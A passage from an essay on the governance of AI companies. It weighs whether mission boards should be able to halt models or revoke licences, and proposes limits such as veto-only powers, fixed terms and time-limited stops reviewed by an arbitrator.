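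Directors may also lack the competence to use strong powers well. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, but it failed to explain the decision or keep the support of its chosen successor. A similar mistake could do more damage if the board could also freeze clusters and revoke licences. Expert staff would help, but directors who cannot judge their advice may defer to the staff instead of the managers.

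The hardest objection concerns legitimacy. Nobody elected the OpenAI Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, yet a board with all these powers could withdraw a tool that hundreds of millions of people use. It could misuse that power to favour a political cause or punish a business partner, and outsiders would find it hard to remove the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that there is "no last checker, only the next one", so adding another body to supervise the board would raise the same problem with that body.

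Oversight would probably be more effective if board members served fixed terms, declared their interests and published reasons for their decisions, including decisions not to act. It would also help if the board responsible for the mission could block decisions but not run the organisation, much as Roman tribunes could veto an official's act but not take over the office. A board that could only refuse a licence would have less to gain from abusing its power than one that could also award the licence to a friend.

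Time limits would further restrain a board's power to stop a model. For example, the OpenAI Foundation might be able to stop a model for 30 days on its own, but need an arbitrator's agreement to extend the stop. The arbitrator would have to understand the evidence and see confidential material, and might wrongly let a dangerous model return. Without a time limit, however, the public would have to trust 11 people it did not choose to decide how long the model stays unavailable.
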